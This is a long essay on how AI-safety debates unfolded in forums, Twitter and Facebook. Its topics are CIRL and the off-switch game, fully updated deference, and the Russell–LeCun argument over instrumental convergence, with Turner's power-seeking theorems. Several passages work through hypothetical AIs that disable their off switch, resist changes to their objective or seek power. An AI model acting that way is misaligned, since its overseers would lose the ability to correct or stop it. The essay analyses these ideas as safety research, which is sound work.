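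| Meeting AI researchers after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 | Private | Many ignored the problem without having concrete reasons |
| Reviews of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Public | The criticisms were weak, and he saw no AI researcher use the tool argument |
| Friends' reports of how their colleagues took the book | Private | Many of its points were new to them |
| A conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, early 2015 | Mostly private, with an open letter afterwards | The strong counterarguments he had expected didn't exist |
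| Learning about deep learning and reinforcement learning | He doesn't say | Agents might be easier to build than tools, and harder to understand than he had thought |

Public argument matters in this account mainly as evidence of what experts think. Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's book before publication and thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, and their reaction surprised him more than anything in the book did.

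Karnofsky writes in the document that he had already known that agents might be easier to build and that AI might be hard to understand, but had thought both unlikely. He links there to the 2012 thread. Yudkowsky had told him at the time that people can't understand most AI algorithms, and Karnofsky came to believe this after watching excitement about deep learning grow. The thread may have helped him recognise what he was seeing, but he doesn't say so. He does credit MIRI with fixing some of the faults he had criticised.

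The two sides kept talking privately and later published some of the transcripts. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky asked who at the institute was doing what. *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014)

begins with the three having to establish what Karnofsky thought about threats to humanity's survival. Yudkowsky said he knew Karnofsky's views mostly from a conference, and Muehlhauser said his last guess about them had apparently been wrong. The critique had explained in great detail why Karnofsky rejected the institute but left Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser unsure what he believed instead.

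Karnofsky became more doubtful about public debate in general. In *Update on how we're thinking about openness and information sharing*, also from September 2016, he still called sharing what Open Philanthropy learned a core value. In February 2017, he wrote in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* that after nearly ten years of explaining his reasoning in public, he could hardly think of a case where a comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed his view. He still received plenty of valuable criticism, but mostly from a few well-informed people who usually knew him or his colleagues in other ways. Those people could follow the work closely partly because so much of it was public, so the private criticism may have depended on the public writing.

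### Blog posts in reply to tweets

Karnofsky later took part in the Discord debates of 2021, but he stayed off Twitter. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he answered people who had tweeted about him months earlier. He compared the effect to insulting someone in person and getting a fax back six years later.

Matthew Barnett, who later wrote the post about MIRI's old arguments, objected in March 2022 to an email Karnofsky had written about when AI would transform the world. Karnofsky had said that a well-known forecasting model predicted this would happen this century however one ran it. Barnett replied that the model assumed computing hardware would double in efficiency every 2.5 years, when the recent figure was closer to 3.5. Karnofsky admitted that his wording had been misleading, but added that a cautious version of the model used 3.5 years, capped future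 progress, and still gave a 50 percent chance by 2100.

Karnofsky and Barnett had also been thinking of different Metaculus questions, and they differed over whether Robin Hanson's computer copies of human brains count as transformative AI. Karnofsky attributed most of the disagreement to his deliberately shortened wording, which came from an email and so wasn't a result of Twitter's length limit. His blog post reprints each tweet above his answer, as replies on the old mailing lists did with earlier messages, but someone who saw only Barnett's thread would have had no reason to look for a response on the blog.

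Another tweet gave Karnofsky roughly the kind of informed criticism he had said in 2017 that public comments rarely provide. He had argued that women were badly treated in many hunter-gatherer societies, relying on a paper that coded whether each society allowed female leaders. William Buckner, who was doing similar coding himself, replied that these decisions are highly subjective. Among the Andaman Islanders, for example, a woman scarifies both boys and girls at their initiation and chooses the design, which may or may not count as leadership. Karnofsky kept his conclusion but agreed that people should read the underlying sources. He hadn't read most of them, partly because they were in expensive out-of-print books, and had published anyway in the hope that someone would point out what he had missed.

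## A framework or a solution? An academic paper read through forum posts, a book and Twitter

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell says he never believed that his best-known idea solves alignment, but that people from LessWrong kept telling him for about ten years that it doesn't. They told him at workshops and conferences, and some came to his laboratory to give talks about it.

Hadfield-Menell proposed the idea in 2016, as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, in a paper with Stuart Russell and two other researchers. Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, later presented the idea to the public as a new basis for AI. In about 2025 Hadfield-Menell complained on Twitter about how LessWrong had treated his work. He then argued for several days with Oliver Habryka, the site's administrator, over whether critics should respond to a paper itself or to everything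 its authors have said.

### Learning a reward that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds on inverse reinforcement learning, an older method in which a program watches somebody act and infers what reward the person is pursuing. The paper describes two problems with using this method for alignment. A robot that adopted a person's desire for coffee would want coffee for itself. The method also assumes that people act as efficiently as they would alone, but a good teacher slows down, explains things and demonstrates mistakes.

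The paper's alternative, CIRL, is a game for two players, a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, a number that describes what the human wants. She knows θ, while the robot starts with probabilities for its possible values, which it updates as it watches her. Because they share the reward, she gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so nobody has to program either behaviour separately.

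In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, since one of each is worth only 1. But if the robot sees two staples, it will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

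Making one paperclip and one staple, followed by 50 of each, is worth 51 in total. Making two staples followed by 90 more is worth 92(1 − θ), and the same plan with paperclips is worth 92θ. She should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed she was acting as if alone would expect her to make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also proved that computing the best pair of strategies is far easier than in most games where the players have different information. In the proof, they treated the human as something a programmer can control along with the robot, which they called "clearly infeasible in reality".

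### When a robot gains from its own off switch

Later that year, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the same approach to ask when a robot would let a human turn it off. The robot can take its planned action at once and prevent the human from interfering, tell her the plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch, or switch itself off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human is rational, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by waiting because her decision depends on something it doesn't know. If she tossed a coin instead, waiting would be worth only −1.

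The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The last column of the table shows how likely the human must be to decide wrongly, in either direction, before the robot does better without her.

| Robot's probability that the action is worth +10 rather than −20 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting is still best |
|---|---|---|---|
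| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the top row, a robot facing a human who makes worse decisions than that switches itself off. In the other rows it goes ahead without asking, and sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and thought it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also warned designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because the robot would defer more but be less useful.

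### What happens when the robot has finished learning

MIRI's objection is about the bottom of that table. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the defunct explanation site Arbital, describes people asking an AI to let them shut it down because they know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. The AI can do better by observing them to learn what they know. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.

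The AI may not even wait until then. If the human in the first example errs one time in ten, waiting for her decision is worth 4.6. If the robot could instead disable its switch, study her until it knew whether the action was worth +10 or −20, and then decide, that plan would be worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had noted in their conclusion that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then choose.

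A robot that ignores people after learning exactly what they want may do them no harm. The danger is that it will learn the wrong thing and be just as unwilling to stop. Scott Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, illustrated this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, and "assistance games" is a later name for games like CIRL.) Its makers try to shut the AI down, and argue that it still needs them because it doesn't know the colour. It asks them, they answer "red", and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

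Russell, whose reply Alexander printed, thought this misunderstood the proposal. An AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better possibility a probability of zero. In Bayesian learning, a program multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the evidence, so no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. An AI that began with a wide range of hypotheses would be cautious, ask permission and keep observing.

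Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't have to be certain. It will stop investigating when it expects further evidence to be worth less than the time and resources needed to get it. It can also foresee that moment and protect itself from shutdown until then. He expected the AI's best guess at that point to still be far from what people value, under any rule for learning values that anybody currently knows how to write down.

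Russell also argued that an AI whose idea of human values was 0.1 percent wrong would still give people at least 99.9 percent of what a perfect one could. That depends on which 0.1 percent is wrong, since people would get little benefit from the rest if the AI left out breathable air. Hadfield-Menell describes one of his own later papers as showing that, under very general conditions, unlimited pursuit of a slightly incomplete goal leaves people about as badly off as possible.

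Alexander didn't feel qualified to say who was right, but he thought the crux was whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. His blog post at least got Russell and Yudkowsky to answer the same passages. Yudkowsky conceded that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. He also conceded that finding one would be progress towards an AI that nobody needs to shut down, but denied that it would help people shut down an AI that had learned the wrong values.

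Lawrence Chan, a doctoral student at CHAI, wrote in the comments that a fellow student had informally surveyed researchers there and found that two thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. Readers who relied on the public statements of Russell, CHAI's founder, would have misjudged the views of most of its researchers.

### How the idea acquired two meanings

Hadfield-Menell says he meant CIRL as a language for describing a class of alignment problems precisely. Someone with a plan for aligning an AI could use it to ask how the plan keeps the AI suitably uncertain about its goal, and what the plan assumes about the people supervising it. In terms of the table, these questions are which row the AI will be in when it matters and how often its supervisors make mistakes. On this reading, it's not much of a criticism to say that CIRL doesn't solve alignment.

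The 2016 paper supports this reading, but it also supports another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that CIRL "provides a framework" for designing algorithms and analysing the incentives of both players. In their last sentence, however, they wrote that "the best solution" is to build machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". A reader could reasonably take that as a plan for building AI.

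Russell argued for such a plan in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, which proposed rebuilding AI around machines that are uncertain about what people want. Habryka later quoted a sentence that he attributed to Russell or others at CHAI, in which a machine has a positive incentive to allow shutdown "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". This claim is stronger than the theorem because it omits a condition that the off-switch paper includes, that the human must be rational enough. A robot that is 90 percent sure its action is good, supervised by someone who errs one time in four, is uncertain but still does better by ignoring her.

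Some people did explain the narrower meaning where LessWrong's readers could find it. Hadfield-Menell gave it in a podcast interview, and a summary appeared on the forum. Rohin Shah, who had been at CHAI, linked to the transcript in a series of posts on value learning and wrote that CIRL was "not meant to be a blueprint" for an aligned AI. But his explanation came in the third part of the series, which contained the view he actually wanted to get across. He said that part got fewer upvotes than most of the first two parts, and he thought it didn't fit the assumptions of most of the forum's readers.

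Other researchers worked through the mathematics in detail in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme. The paper extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and reduced the robot's choice to five statistics. It described the original assumptions about error as unrealistic but treated the game as a useful model of an important problem. This is close to the response Hadfield-Menell says he wanted.

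### The argument on Twitter

The Twitter exchange most likely took place in 2025. Hadfield-Menell said he was raising the matter "a decade later", and another participant, Andrew Critch, referred to the two years or so since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Hadfield-Menell, who was at MIT by the time of the exchange, posted a new thread on each of five days.

Hadfield-Menell began by saying that LessWrong seemed "intentionally designed" to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. His first example was an economist who had posted a theoretical model there. By his account, everyone told the economist that the assumptions were false, and nobody asked what followed from them. He wouldn't name the economist. Habryka asked for a link and, when he didn't get one, guessed that the story was misleading. Hadfield-Menell then turned to CIRL, which he could discuss openly.

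Habryka thought it absurd to say that LessWrong had dismissed CIRL. He counted more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about it. He had read the paper more than five times and estimated that he had spent over 50 hours on the subject. In his view, the critics were answering Russell, who was more prominent and did treat CIRL as something like a solution. Habryka searched the site and found no comment in which Hadfield-Menell explained that he meant something else.

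Hadfield-Menell confirmed that he had never posted on LessWrong. He had explained the idea in person to many of its users, and he expected a hostile reception on the site. Damon Sasi, who sided with Habryka on this, replied that Hadfield-Menell could hardly call a forum unwelcoming if he had never tried it.

This is a good answer to a complaint about the website, but much of Hadfield-Menell's complaint was about conversations. He said that people came to his office, told him what his paper meant, and wouldn't believe him when he denied it. If so, they didn't need a forum post to correct them, because he had already done it in person. Nobody recorded those conversations, but two other people partly supported his account. Chan said Hadfield-Menell had explained the distinction several times, starting in about 2017, to him and to others who frequented LessWrong. Critch said he too had continually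 corrected strange misreadings of CIRL by fans of LessWrong and MIRI, and that this was part of why he went to work at Berkeley.

Hadfield-Menell did offer one example in writing. In a 2018 workshop paper, Ryan Carey said he was relaxing an assumption of earlier work so that the robot's model of human preferences could be wrong. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that a 2017 paper of his, which Carey cited, had already studied robots with wrong models. The sentence he quoted from Carey doesn't contradict this, though readers could easily think it does. If Carey did make a mistake, Russell's book can't explain it, because Carey was discussing the academic papers and the book came out a year later.

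### Reviewers who wanted an algorithm

If LessWrong's culture had caused the misreading, academics should have avoided it. Hadfield-Menell said they did, and that he could easily explain the idea to anyone who had taken an introductory AI course. Chan agreed with him about what the paper meant, but recalled that the rate at which peer reviewers understood the distinction was "embarrassingly low".

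Chan recalled that CHAI researchers had submitted a paper comparing assistance games with methods that learn a reward first and then act on it. They meant it as an analysis, but the reviewers judged it as a new algorithm and criticized it harshly. He also recalled reviewers complaining that a paper he had worked on himself contained no new algorithm and just applied a standard training method to a hard problem. These are one author's memories, and authors tend to resent bad reviews, but they are more specific than Hadfield-Menell's general impression.

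Chan noted that some of CHAI's own papers better fit the reading of CIRL as an algorithm. One of them, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018), whose authors include Hadfield-Menell and Russell, presented an exponentially faster way to solve CIRL games. The method could handle larger problems and didn't need to assume that the human is rational. A reviewer who had read that paper would have had some reason to expect an algorithm in the next one too.

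Machine-learning reviewers had probably not been reading MIRI's objections, so the two groups seem to have arrived at similar misreadings for different reasons. Reviewers look for methods because their field rewards them, while people on LessWrong look for solutions because they are worried about extinction. Critch had noticed the same habit in the forum's comments. He said that if an author writes that something would help, somebody will reliably reply that it isn't enough, so he recommends starting every post with a warning that the idea won't save the world.

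Chan thought that someone who understood CIRL might have improved matters a lot with about 25 hours of work, by using it to analyse the alignment proposals that LessWrong's readers already cared about. This would have shown them what the framework was for. He had considered writing something in 2022 but felt the moment had passed.

### Does a paper stand alone?

Hadfield-Menell believes that researchers should judge an idea by the paper that introduced it. In his view, a published paper is fixed, and it doesn't usually matter who wrote it. If a co-author exaggerates in a book, critics should criticise the book. Habryka thinks it would be foolish to throw away evidence about what an idea means, and said he would use "all the context I have available", including books, tweets, reputations and conversations. He imagined a mathematical paper on self-driving cars whose author also writes a blog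 post urging companies to put the algorithm on the road, and thought critics would of course discuss the two together. Hadfield-Menell answered that they should evaluate the algorithm by the paper and attack the blog post for misusing it.

The right approach depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader can check whether a robot in the off-switch game should wait for the human without consulting Russell's book. But Habryka also wanted to know whether talented people should spend years on CIRL, and he thought too many had. Many of them presumably started because of the larger claims, so it made sense to examine those. Habryka's norm gives critics a good reason to argue with Russell, but it doesn't justify continuing to attribute Russell's view to Hadfield-Menell after he has said he doesn't hold it.

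The paper also needed more context than Hadfield-Menell acknowledged. During the exchange, Habryka talked to Daniel Filan, another former CHAI student, who showed him an aspect of the off-switch paper that Habryka had missed. Habryka then understood better what Hadfield-Menell meant by a framework, and said he couldn't have learned this from the CIRL paper, despite all his rereading.

Much of the quarrel was about whether academics follow Hadfield-Menell's norm. He first said that "academic communities" in general did, with law as an exception. Tim Hua objected that this was definitely false in economics. Hadfield-Menell then said it was roughly true in computer science, and later that he had only been describing his own work as an author and reviewer, where reviewing is nearly always double-blind (neither side knows the other's name). Habryka accepted that Hadfield-Menell might well be right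 about the top of computer science. They kept arguing about whether he had claimed more than that, as he had in his first statement.

Hadfield-Menell asked Grok, the chatbot available on Twitter, to referee. To avoid favouring himself, he wrote his question as if he were a sceptic who thought the norm was made up. Sasi pointed out that it was still the wrong question, because it was about whether academics ignore who wrote a paper, and Habryka had mainly been disputing that they ignore what the author says about it elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell replied that he had quoted the statement Habryka called made up. Habryka suggested asking more language models. A chatbot can look up how common blind review is, but the two sides hadn't agreed on what to ask, so Grok's answer became another point of dispute.

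### What the branches hid

When several people reply to the same tweet, each reply starts its own branch, and a reader who follows one can easily miss the rest. The first argument about CIRL split into about nine branches. Chan's evidence about reviewers was in one, and Hadfield-Menell's description of a decade of conversations at conferences was in another. Someone who read only the branch about academic authorship would have seen two people argue about law journals and economics and barely mention robots.

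The daily threads made attribution less accurate. On the third day of the main exchange, Hadfield-Menell opened by summarising Habryka's position as "it's good you felt unwelcome b/c you deserved it". He also wrote that Habryka had explicitly endorsed misinterpreting his work on purpose. Habryka had said only that he would judge ideas using all the available context. He protested in a reply, but people who had missed the earlier days would see the summary first because it opened a new thread.

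Habryka then spent over an hour writing a long reply. He opened by saying that academics follow Hadfield-Menell's norms less than Hadfield-Menell claimed. Later in the reply, he conceded that what Hadfield-Menell had wanted to do with the paper had received little engagement, that this was sad, and that many people had probably made some kind of mistake. He still thought a LessWrong post would have fixed it. Hadfield-Menell saw the opening and missed the largest concession anyone made to him that week. He said he hadn't read the rest and wouldn't, and Habryka called him a dick.

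A LessWrong user later collected the exchange into a post of about 27,000 words, because people said they had found it informative but had missed key parts. The post puts the branches in order, restores the quoted tweets, and moves short side discussions into footnotes. Readers can see the concession and compare Hadfield-Menell's summaries with what Habryka wrote.

One footnote corrects an error that Twitter helped create. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, had linked to a dismissive comment by Yudkowsky under one of Kulveit's own posts, and Hadfield-Menell cited it as the top comment there. Kulveit explained that the comment had a score of only 1 on the Alignment Forum before he shared the link. Its score rose afterwards, which he guessed was mostly for tribal reasons. Anyone checking Hadfield-Menell's claim would have seen a popular comment without knowing that the Twitter argument had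 made it popular.

A few people did learn something. Hadfield-Menell had told one commenter "I don't think you're a serious person", but the commenter later thanked Chan for his explanations. Russell's public statements had long given the commenter a mildly negative impression of CHAI, and he now thought he should look into its work properly. Chan remarked that Twitter seemed "even more intentionally designed" than LessWrong to stop people with different commitments from having a good conversation.

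Hadfield-Menell said at the end that he had wanted one of these arguments to happen in public so that more people would know what they were like. He called this one "endless and repetitive". The transcript is much easier to follow than the argument was at the time, but it leaves out an earlier day of discussion and many replies that only stated an opinion.

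## Instrumental convergence in Facebook comments, 2019 and 2026

On 26 September 2019, less than two weeks before he published *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argued with Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, under one of LeCun's Facebook posts. Russell defended and LeCun disputed instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who had recently shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, tried to mediate. By 2026 Bengio was making Russell's argument, and he and LeCun were arguing about whether an AI should have goals at all.

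### The coffee robot

LeCun had posted a link to "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written for *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In their view, AI lacks the survival instinct that animals evolved because it never had to evolve. Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, later copied the comments to the forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

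One commenter, Elliot Olds, wrote that he had never seen LeCun address the actual worry. An AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because it can't earn anything while off, and would seek power to help it earn more.

Russell offered a simpler case using a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between situations and collects rewards. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off on the way, and the robot can press a button to switch off the human first. Its best strategy is to press the button. Russell wrote that the robot has no hatred and no survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

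Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and someone will switch it off before it delivers with probability *p*. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, so it gains *p* by disabling it, however small *p* is. Now suppose the designers subtract a penalty *c* for disabling the switch. The expected reward for doing so falls to 1 − *c*, so the robot leaves the switch alone whenever *c* is greater than *p*.

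Russell was right about the robot he described, which had *c* = 0. LeCun was talking about robots that people would actually build, and he thought no competent designer would leave *c* at zero. Because these claims are compatible, the two could argue for so long without either making a mathematical mistake.

They disagreed about whether designers can set the right penalty for disabling the off switch. If finishing a job is worth *V* to a robot, and *p* is the chance that it will be switched off first, disabling the switch gains it *pV*. A penalty that deters one robot may therefore be far too small for another with a larger *pV*.

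| Robot's job | Value of finishing | Chance that someone switches it off first | Gain from disabling the switch | Is a penalty of 0.05 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching coffee among trusting colleagues | 1 | 1% | 0.01 | Yes |
| Fetching coffee among nervous colleagues | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | No |
| Trading shares | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | No |

The designers could choose an enormous penalty, but then a robot that calculates a tiny chance of bumping into the switch might not enter the kitchen. The penalty also covers only the actions the designers thought of. If they penalise pressing the switch but not locking the kitchen door with the human outside, the robot will lock the door.

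### "Unbelievably stupid"

LeCun didn't answer Olds or Russell until Bengio said he would be curious to hear LeCun's response. LeCun then gave five reasons not to worry.

He first pointed out that once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself and anyone can turn it off. This is true in the model, but Russell's robot presses the button before it delivers the coffee, and Olds's trader never finishes its task.

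LeCun also wrote that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and rather incompetent not to include a way to add more safeguards later. A LessWrong reader objected that LeCun hadn't specified any safeguards, and that people don't have to be stupid to fail at something nobody yet knows how to do.

His last two reasons were about what people could do if the safeguards failed. He argued that even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person far more intelligent than it is. People could also build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. With similar computing power, he argued, the second would win "because specialized machines always beat general ones". That claim has since looked weaker, as general language models won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad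 a year after specialised systems had missed it by one point.

Zador questioned whether pressing the button was the best strategy. He argued that a robot that isn't all-powerful takes a considerable risk if it kills people, because they may retaliate or send protector robots after it. An all-powerful robot has endless alternatives, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

The model can include the risk of retaliation. If retaliation stops the delivery with probability *r*, disabling the switch is worth 1 − *r*, so the robot should do it only when *r* is less than *p*. Zador's argument therefore works well for weak robots, but less well as robots become more capable and *r* falls. The force field doesn't resolve Russell's concern, which was about any robot that nobody can switch off, whether or not it kills anyone.

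Russell answered sarcastically, comparing Zador to someone who denies that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador thought the equation *X* + *Y* = 4 was a better analogy. He said the killer robot was like the solution *X* = 642 and *Y* = −638, which is correct but which nobody would expect. Russell was again talking about what follows from his assumptions, while Zador was talking about what a real machine would probably do.

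### An insult from a magazine

LeCun raised a grievance unrelated to the thread, writing that Russell "has called me stupid" in *Vanity Fair*. He pasted in what he called the juicy bit of the 2017 article, where Russell says LeCun's view of self-preservation is "simply and mathematically false" and adds, "People have explained this to LeCun in very simple terms."

The passage is condescending, but Russell hadn't used the word "stupid". LeCun quoted it in full, so readers could check this, much as Yudkowsky's readers could check what Hibbard had written in 2001.

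The magazine passage also introduced a less careful version of Russell's argument. He had told the interviewer that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. The coffee example doesn't establish that, and a robot whose only goal is to be off is an exception. Russell had been more precise on Facebook, but LeCun was now replying to both versions.

LeCun then made a clearer mistake. He wrote that it missed the point to argue that "emotions of survival etc will inevitably lead to dangerous behavior", but Russell had just said that the danger had nothing to do with emotions. LeCun began the same comment by saying he couldn't tell whether Russell was addressing him or Zador. Facebook's shallow nesting may have caused that confusion, but it doesn't explain the misattribution, since Russell's statement was in the comment LeCun was answering.

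### Bengio's summary

Two other researchers, Francesca Rossi and Richard Mallah, joined in before Bengio tried to summarise. Rossi agreed that aligning machines with human values was essential and asked why anyone would build one that wasn't. Mallah replied that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies can make money from AI before it is safe enough. Russell said people build misaligned machines all the time, because the standard method in AI is to assume a fixed, known objective and optimise it.

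Bengio then summarised the argument. In his account, LeCun and Zador thought it would be stupid to give machines an instinct for dominance. Russell answered that dangerous behaviour could arise without one if a machine's objective was slightly wrong. LeCun and Zador replied that people would add rules to protect themselves. Russell doubted that the rules could ever cover everything, and thought a powerful enough machine might exploit the gaps. In summarising the exchange, Bengio also corrected LeCun's mistake about emotions without pointing it out.

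Russell had responded to the idea of defensive robots only by joking that the National Rifle Association would approve. Bengio inferred that Russell was worried about armed robots whose own values might be wrong, and said that this was an inference. Bengio also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of solving the alignment problem, while Russell would still consider the remaining risk too high. Nobody had given a number, but the suggestion was useful because two people can agree about a probability and disagree about whether it is acceptable.

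Zador agreed with much of Bengio's summary, and Russell asked for no changes to his part. LeCun commented that societies had been designing objectives for superhuman entities, such as corporations and governments, for thousands of years by passing laws. He also objected to the phrase "defensive military robots", saying he meant something more like a police force with jurisdiction only over AI systems. The first comment was a new argument, so LeCun asked for only one correction. Bengio therefore did much better than Robin Hanson had when he tried to summarise Yudkowsky in 2008. It may have helped that Bengio was summarising other people's disagreement, although he had views of his own and added them afterwards.

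The thread then became more specific in two comments, one by LeCun and one by Bengio. LeCun proposed that if an AI could outwit people's attempts to set its objective, people could build an equally powerful AI to set the objective for them. He compared this to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network, the generator, produces images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio, a co-inventor of GANs, replied that discriminators are biased. If the discriminator stops learning, the generator eventually produces the same output repeatedly because the discriminator accepts it. An AI that sets objectives for another might have similar weaknesses.

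### Facebook's own objective

LeCun's best evidence that people can correct a bad objective came from his employer, Facebook. He wrote that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

Russell asked why Facebook had stopped optimizing for clicks. He answered that clicks had been the wrong objective, and that Facebook had given it to a system billions of people used. He thought this proved his point. LeCun called the story unremarkable, saying that companies and governments always find bad side effects and correct them.

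Both interpretations fit the facts. The company changed the objective without having to fight the software. But its engineers weren't stupid and had still chosen badly, so LeCun's confidence in designers looks too strong. Russell made a similar point about climate change after LeCun wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell said that nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to threaten humanity, but they anticipated global warming decades ago and campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon.

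Near the end, LeCun listed points he thought they might agree on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update an AI's objective and must do so when bad effects appear. It should also be easy to train small parts of the objective through ordinary interaction, as people do with children. He thought they might still disagree about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system with a bad objective that "(somehow)" nobody could modify.

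This was close to a crux, and "somehow" is the important word in it. The coffee model suggests one way it could happen. A robot that expects people to change its objective so that it fetches less coffee has the same reason to prevent the change as it had to disable the switch. Bengio instead answered that mistakes do more harm as agents become more powerful, leaving less time to correct them. In the comments that Pace copied, Russell didn't respond to the list.

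### Who saw the thread

Pace corrected typos, improved the formatting and offered to make changes if participants asked. Researchers could comment on his copy on the Alignment Forum, and everyone else could comment on a public version. One LessWrong reader thanked him because "a Facebook thread is a terrible format for a public debate" and said they would never have found the debate otherwise.

The copy also reached journalists. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) linked to it two weeks after the argument and correctly explained that the subject was instrumental convergence. It printed Russell's example and all five of LeCun's reasons almost in full, but reduced Russell's replies to one sentence about climate change. It didn't mention Facebook's abandoned objectives, Bengio's summary or LeCun's list of possible agreements. The article therefore made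 the two sides look much further apart than they were by the end of the thread.

### Turner's theorems

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, had spent that summer trying to prove that instrumental convergence was real. When the thread appeared, he wanted to send the participants a paper that formalised the question, but he hadn't yet worked out how to formalise it.

Turner reviewed Pace's post about a year and a half later, for LessWrong's annual review of 2019 posts. He called the debate "really, really confused" and didn't think people had significantly changed their minds. Rob Bensinger had suggested that the thread might help newcomers learn what leading researchers thought, but Turner feared it would disorient them. He conceded that LeCun and Zador had a good point, since designers choose an AI's objective and it isn't obvious why they would choose one that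 rewards seeking power. But he thought nobody had noticed that they should be debating how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given the AI's environment and the objectives it might plausibly have.

Turner put most of his detailed criticism in a Google document, where he annotated the thread comment by comment. This was the most thorough check of the thread's logic, but it seems to have disappeared when he later lost access to his university account. The Facebook comments survive because Pace copied them.

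Turner and four co-authors published their theorems in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, under the title "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". The paper defines power, roughly, as an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To illustrate its main argument, suppose a robot can let someone switch it off, or stay on and then choose one of three rooms to stay in. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to these four outcomes, and being switched off gets the highest reward in only 6. In the other 18, or 75 percent, a robot that gives enough weight to later rewards does best by staying on. With 99 rooms, staying on would be best in 99 percent of cases.

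The theorems replace "any goal whatsoever" with "most goals". Most goals favor staying on because it keeps more options open, so the best option is more likely to be among them. But the theorems don't refute LeCun, because designers don't choose rewards at random. If engineers nearly always choose objectives from the 25 percent, the robot will nearly always let them switch it off. Turner's work made it much clearer what the two sides disagreed about, but only evidence about designers and training could show who was right.

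The extra precision also made the argument harder to follow. One LessWrong user wrote that he understood instrumental convergence very well but couldn't understand Turner's paper after spending hours on it. Turner answered that most readers had grasped the important parts and that he was rewriting the paper. He didn't plan to send the argument to LeCun and the others until it had passed peer review, which happened about two years after the Facebook thread.

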